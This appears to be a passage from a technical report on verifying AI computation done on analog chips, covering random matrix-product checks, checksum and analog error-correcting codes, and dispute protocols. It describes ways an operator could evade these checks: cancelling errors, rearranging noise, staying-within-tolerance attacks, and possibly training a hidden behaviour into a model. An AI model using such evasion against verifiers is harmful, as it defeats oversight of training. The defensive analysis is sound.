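The left side is a sum of the recorded outputs with random signs. On the right side, rᵀW is a row of 256 numbers that the verifier computes once and reuses for every input multiplied by the same weights. Checking each further input then takes 256 additions and 256 multiply-adds instead of 65,536 multiply-adds.

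*Maverick* (2026), which proposes a way to check language models run by someone else, notes that the method saves nothing for a single input, because computing rᵀW takes as much work as computing Wx. The method suits training much better, because a batch can send millions of tokens through the same weights.

Suppose there is no noise and the error e = y − Wx has a nonzero entry e_j. Once all the other signs are fixed, choosing +1 or −1 for r_j gives two sums that differ by 2e_j, so at most one of them can be zero. A wrong result therefore passes with a probability of at most one half, and k repetitions with new signs reduce this bound to 2⁻ᵏ.

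Noise means that the verifier has to accept sums that are merely close to zero. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, calculate the effect for rounding errors. They draw the entries of r from a bell curve, so that with exact arithmetic a wrong product passes with probability zero. If the verifier accepts differences up to ε, the probability is at most

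2Φ(ε/σ̃) − 1,

where σ̃ depends only on the error in the product, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A small error can therefore hide behind a large tolerance. For rounding on a digital processor, ε is tiny, but for an analog core it is not.

If a core has 256 outputs, each with independent noise of one converter step, the random sum of the noise has a standard deviation of √256 = 16 steps. With the verifier's alarm set at 64 steps, or four standard deviations, about one in 16,000 unaltered products triggers it. The table shows the chance of an alarm if the operator changes the recorded codes.

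| Change to the codes | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.006% |
| Every output, independently, by about 1 step | 0.5% |
| Every output, independently, by about 10 steps | 69% |
| One output by 14 steps | 0.1% |
| One output by 100 steps | 99% |

In the third row, for example, the variance per output is 10² + 1² = 101, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(256 · 101) ≈ 161 steps and exceeds 64 in 69% of cases. The fourth row is the change from code 11 to code 25, which the random sum almost always misses, though recomputing that one output would reveal it.

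Small changes can be detected if the operator makes them in many products. The square of the random sum averages 256 for honest codes and 512 if every output is also changed independently by one step. Over 10,000 inputs, the average for honest codes would usually be within about 4 of 256, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. But this test requires knowing the noise level precisely. If a warmer chip has 5% more noise, the average rises to 282, about the same as if every output had been changed independently by a third of a step.

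### Checksum columns

An analog core can also compute a sum of its outputs itself. The designer adds a column whose weight in each row is the sum of the other weights in that row. Its output should then equal the sum of the other outputs, because

Σ_i Σ_k x_k w_ik = Σ_k x_k (Σ_i w_ik).

This is Freivalds' check with r fixed at (1, 1, …, 1).

Roth (2017), in *Fault-Tolerant Dot-Product Engines*, uses an extra column to detect errors in whole-number products. In one example, the weights are 0 or 1, and the fourth column makes the sum of every row even:

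| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Check column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The input (1, 1, 0) gives the outputs (1, 1, 0, 2), which add up to 4. For any whole-number input, the sum is even. If a converter returns 2 instead of 1 for the first column, the sum becomes 5, which is odd, so there must be an error. A second error of the same size would make the sum even again. With more check columns, the chip can also correct an error. For one-bit weights, nine check columns out of 255 are enough to correct a single error of one unit. These checks work only if the outputs are almost always exact, as in the cores that use residues. With noise of one step in every output, the sum would be odd about half the time.

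*Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations* (Parrini, Soliman and colleagues, 2024) combines two kinds of checksum. Extra columns add up the outputs within each array, and an extra array adds up the outputs in the same position across several arrays. A mismatch in both locates the faulty column, and the size of the mismatch is the correction.

Parrini and colleagues simulated random errors in image classifiers with 4-bit weights. In one network with ferroelectric memory cells, the errors cut accuracy to 12% of its normal value. Checksums that covered all four bits detected 99.9% of the errors and restored accuracy to 99%. With resistive memory, the checksums detected 97% of the errors and raised accuracy from 64% to 96%. But they needed 112 to 225% more memory cells, depending on how many arrays shared them. Building everything three times would need 200% more.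 The tests covered only inference. During training, the chip would also have to recompute the checksum weights whenever the other weights changed.

### Codes that allow for noise

Roth later proposed a model for cores in which every output is slightly wrong. The recorded result is

y = c + ε + e,

where c is the correct result, ε is ordinary noise of at most δ in each output, and e contains a few larger errors, called outliers. The decoder may ignore the noise but has to detect or locate every outlier larger than Δ. A good code keeps Δ/δ small.

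An example with a single checksum shows why this is difficult. Suppose there are three outputs, and a fourth column computes minus their sum, so that all four values should add up to 0. If δ is one step, noise can move the total by up to 4 steps, so the alarm has to be set just above 4. An outlier of 7 in one output can then go undetected, because noise in the other direction can reduce the total to 3. Only outliers larger than 8 are certain to trigger the alarm, so Δ/δ is 8.

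Roth, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Height Profile of Analog Error-Correcting Codes*, describe this limit with a quantity called the m-height. It is the largest possible ratio, among all correct results, of the biggest entry to the (m+1)-th biggest, ignoring signs. A code can locate τ outliers, and detect up to σ more, exactly if

Δ/δ ≥ 2(h_{2τ+σ} + 1),

where h_{2τ+σ} is the height for m = 2τ + σ. In the example, (3, −1, −1, −1) is a possible correct result, since it adds up to 0, and no other has a larger ratio between its two biggest entries. The 1-height is therefore 3, and detecting one outlier requires a ratio of 2(3 + 1) = 8, as before. The height matters because an outlier of 3 with errors of −1 elsewhere looks just like a change from one correct result to another.

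Calculating the height of a long code takes a lot of computation. The algorithm of Roth and colleagues solves 256 small optimization problems to find the 1-height of a code with 256 columns, but about 700 million to find the 4-height.

In many cases, mathematicians now know the best possible ratio for detecting a single outlier. With n columns in total, one of them a check column, the ratio is 2n. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds on The Single-Error Detection Threshold for Analog Error-Correcting Codes*, proved that with several check columns it is 2n divided by the number of check columns, provided the other columns can be split evenly among them. Giving each group of columns its own checksum achieves this ratio. The table applies the result to a core with 256 columns.

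| Check columns | Other columns | Smallest possible Δ/δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 512 |
| 2 | 254 | 256 |
| 16 | 240 | 32 |
| 64 | 192 | 8 |
| 128 | 128 | 4 |

If δ is one converter step, a single checksum guarantees nothing on a 9-bit converter, because no code can be wrong by more than 511 steps. The last row amounts to building every column twice.

Locating an outlier is harder than detecting it. With two check columns in 256, the smallest possible ratio is about 26,600. *Optimal Exponent of the Single-Error Correction Threshold with Fixed Redundancy* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with n columns and a fixed number r of check columns, the ratio must grow at least in proportion to n^{1+1/(r−1)}. Known codes achieve this growth rate. Doubling the number of columns therefore multiplies the smallest possible ratio by about 4 with two check columns and by about 2.8 with three.

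These limits assume the worst possible combination of noise values, which independent noise rarely produces. With noise of one step in each of 256 outputs and an alarm at 64 steps, a plain sum would almost always catch an outlier of 128 steps, although detection is guaranteed only from 512 steps. The worst case still matters if someone chooses the errors deliberately.

### Why the operator must not know the check in advance

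Designers of checksums and analog codes want to protect a core from faults, such as a cell stuck at one value. Nobody chooses these faults so that they cancel out, but an operator who falsifies the record can choose changes that do. For example, the operator can raise one output by 14 steps and lower another by 14, which leaves the sum the same. The operator can also change the check column's code to match the falsified outputs.

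Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give an example of the problem in *A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes for Crossbar Based In-Memory Computing*, although they discuss it only as a case beyond the code's capability. Their code repeats one value twelve times, with δ = 1 and Δ = 4, and can locate up to five outliers and detect a sixth. Suppose the correct value is 0, but seven copies read 5 and the other five read 3. All twelve are within 1 of 4, so the decoder decodes the value as 4 and reports no outliers. An operator could easily produce such a pattern.

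A random check avoids this if the operator learns the random numbers only after committing to the codes. Ji and colleagues give the example of a matrix product with rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). If a fault swaps the columns, the rows become (6, 5) and (6, 7). The row sums are still 11 and 13 and both column sums 12, so a fixed checksum scheme misses the swap. If the verifier instead subtracts the second column from the first, the result is (−1, 1) for the correct product and (1, −1) for the swapped one. The verifier can calculate the correct values from the original matrices without computing their product.

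If the operator knew these signs beforehand, it could choose errors that cancel in this combination too. With 256 outputs, it could change 255 of them freely and use the last one to balance the sum. The parties should therefore draw the signs, and the outputs to recompute, after the operator commits, just as they do with the segments. They can use one list of signs for all the products in a segment once the operator has committed to the whole segment.

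A checksum column can't work this way, because the operator has to program its weights before the multiplication and would know them even if they were random. The column still helps an honest operator, who can use it to find a broken cell early instead of explaining thousands of outliers to a verifier later.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

The operator and the verifier may disagree about a result, and a third party may then have to decide who is right without repeating the run. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a way to do this for digital training. Two parties have run the same program and got different results, and a referee with little computing power finds the mistake:

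1. Both parties hash the training state at, say, 20 points, and the referee finds the first difference, as with Srivastava and colleagues' rounding logs. The parties then repeat the stretch before it with 20 more closely spaced hashes, and continue until a single training step remains.
2. For that step, both parties hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee looks for the first operation where the inputs agree but the outputs don't.
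3. The referee repeats only this operation.

With 20 points per round, each party has to repeat less than 6% of the run, and the saved weights for a model with 8 billion parameters take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 points, the repeated share falls to about 1%, but storage rises to a few terabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

The hashes have to match exactly, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every type of GPU. The software made training and running a billion-parameter model about 60% slower.

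With a converter record, this method also works for the digital part of an analog run, because both parties insert the same codes. It can settle a dispute about which weights or which input went into a product, but to check the product itself, the referee has to use a tolerance. The digitally computed Wx practically never equals the recorded output, so an exact comparison would reject almost all products from an honest run. To check one output of a core with 256 rows, the referee needs only 256 weights, 256 inputs and one code, or about half a kilobyte at 8 bits each, plus the hashes that connect them to the commitments.

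*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for GPUs that round differently. It uses tolerances throughout the search. A challenger repeats the operator's computation and starts a dispute if the results differ too much. In each round, the operator divides the disputed part of the network into pieces, and the challenger picks the first piece whose output is outside the tolerance. When one operation remains, either a calculation of the largest possible rounding error or a committee's majority vote decides the dispute.

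The committee uses measured thresholds. Yao and colleagues obtained them by running each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU and comparing the results of every operation. They recorded the size of the differences at several percentiles, from the smallest 1% to the maximum, and multiplied the largest values by three. For language models, these thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated rounding bounds.

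They then tested whether an operator could change a model's answer while keeping every error within the tolerance. An optimization program with access to the model and the thresholds searched for small errors in the intermediate results that would together change the answer. The table shows the highest success rate for each model.

| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
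| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rounding bound that holds with high probability | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Worst-case rounding bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |

The attacks failed even when Yao and colleagues tripled the width of the measured thresholds, and none of the 1,000 honest runs per model led to a dispute. Finding the disputed operation took 11 to 13 rounds when each round divided the network in two. To do this, the challenger performed 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of a normal forward pass. Without a dispute, the system slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. These are good results, but the tests covered only inference, and the tolerances were far smaller than an analog core would need.

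A verifier of an analog run can skip most of the search because the replay supplies the exact input of every product. The more useful idea for analog chips is to measure each operation's normal errors in advance, commit to thresholds for the whole distribution of those errors, and use the thresholds to judge the disputed product.

### What an operator can do within the tolerance

The measured thresholds probably wouldn't succeed on analog cores as they did on GPUs. In tests by Yao and colleagues, results from different GPUs typically differed by a millionth to a hundred-thousandth. Luquin and colleagues simulated read noise of about 2.5% of the typical spread of the results. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the tolerance for an analog core would have to be thousands of times wider.

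The failed attacks on Qwen3-8B closed about 4% of the gap between the model's original answer and the attacker's target with the normal thresholds, and about 10% with thresholds three times as wide. If progress continued at this rate, thresholds around 30 times as wide would be enough for many attacks to succeed.

An operator could even falsify codes without changing the distribution of the errors. Suppose the core computes 256 outputs, each with noise of one step. Before committing, the operator rearranges the noise values among the outputs, putting positive errors where a higher output helps the operator and negative errors where a lower one does. A verifier who checks the sizes of the errors finds exactly the expected distribution, and a random sum behaves as it would with the original noise.

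The effect on training could be much larger, though. Ordinary noise in 256 outputs moves the result by about one step in any given direction, but an operator who rearranges that noise well can move the result by almost 16 steps in a chosen direction. Over 10,000 products, ordinary errors would partly cancel and add up to about 100 steps, while deliberate errors would not cancel and would add up to almost 160,000.

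A verifier who guessed the direction could detect this, because the errors would line up with it. There are too many directions to test them all, but the verifier could test obvious candidates, such as the direction that makes the model better at a prohibited task. Signing the codes inside the converter would prevent the operator from swapping noise values, but not from influencing the signal before conversion.

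It isn't known whether an operator could use this freedom to train a hidden behaviour into a model. Srivastava and colleagues judged a similar attack on their rounding log to be weak, but a false entry in that log changes a value far less than one converter step does. The operator would have to work out which errors help, and this would probably require a second, digital training run alongside the analog one.

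### When the weights are analog too

If analog devices store the weights, the verifier has no exact Wx to compare with the codes. An approximate copy of the weights helps only a little. If the copy's errors are independent and about 10% as large as a typical weight, the predicted outputs will be wrong by about 10% of their typical spread. On a 9-bit converter whose range covers eight standard deviations, that is 6.4 steps, compared with about 1.5 steps for the read noise. The verifier would need a tolerance more than four times as wide as it would for read noise alone.

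In some designs, the verifier could do better by estimating the weights from the record itself. Each column of a core with 256 rows has 256 unknown weights. If the chip processes a large batch without changing them, each input adds one equation per column, and the verifier can find the weights that best fit all the equations. With 25,600 sufficiently varied inputs, the estimated weights would predict the outputs with an error of about a tenth of the noise. The verifier could then test individual codes almost as strictly as if it knew the weights. The backward pass uses the same devices, so the weights estimated from the forward codes should also predict the backward codes.

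This works only if the weights stay constant for long enough. Drift would make the estimate less accurate, and Tiki-Taka changes its gradient array after every example, so each example is processed by a slightly different array. The inputs to both the forward and the backward pass also have to vary in enough ways to distinguish all the weights.

Even a perfect fit would show only that the codes are consistent with some matrix. To connect this matrix to the declared training, the verifier would have to check whether its estimated changes between batches match the pulses that the replay computes. If a pulse should change a weight by 0.05 on average but can change it by 0.03 to 0.07, the verifier has to accept the whole range. An operator could then invent a matrix whose weights always change by 0.07 in one direction and 0.03 in the other. To notice this, the verifier would need to know how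 that device normally responds to pulses, which can change with its state and age.
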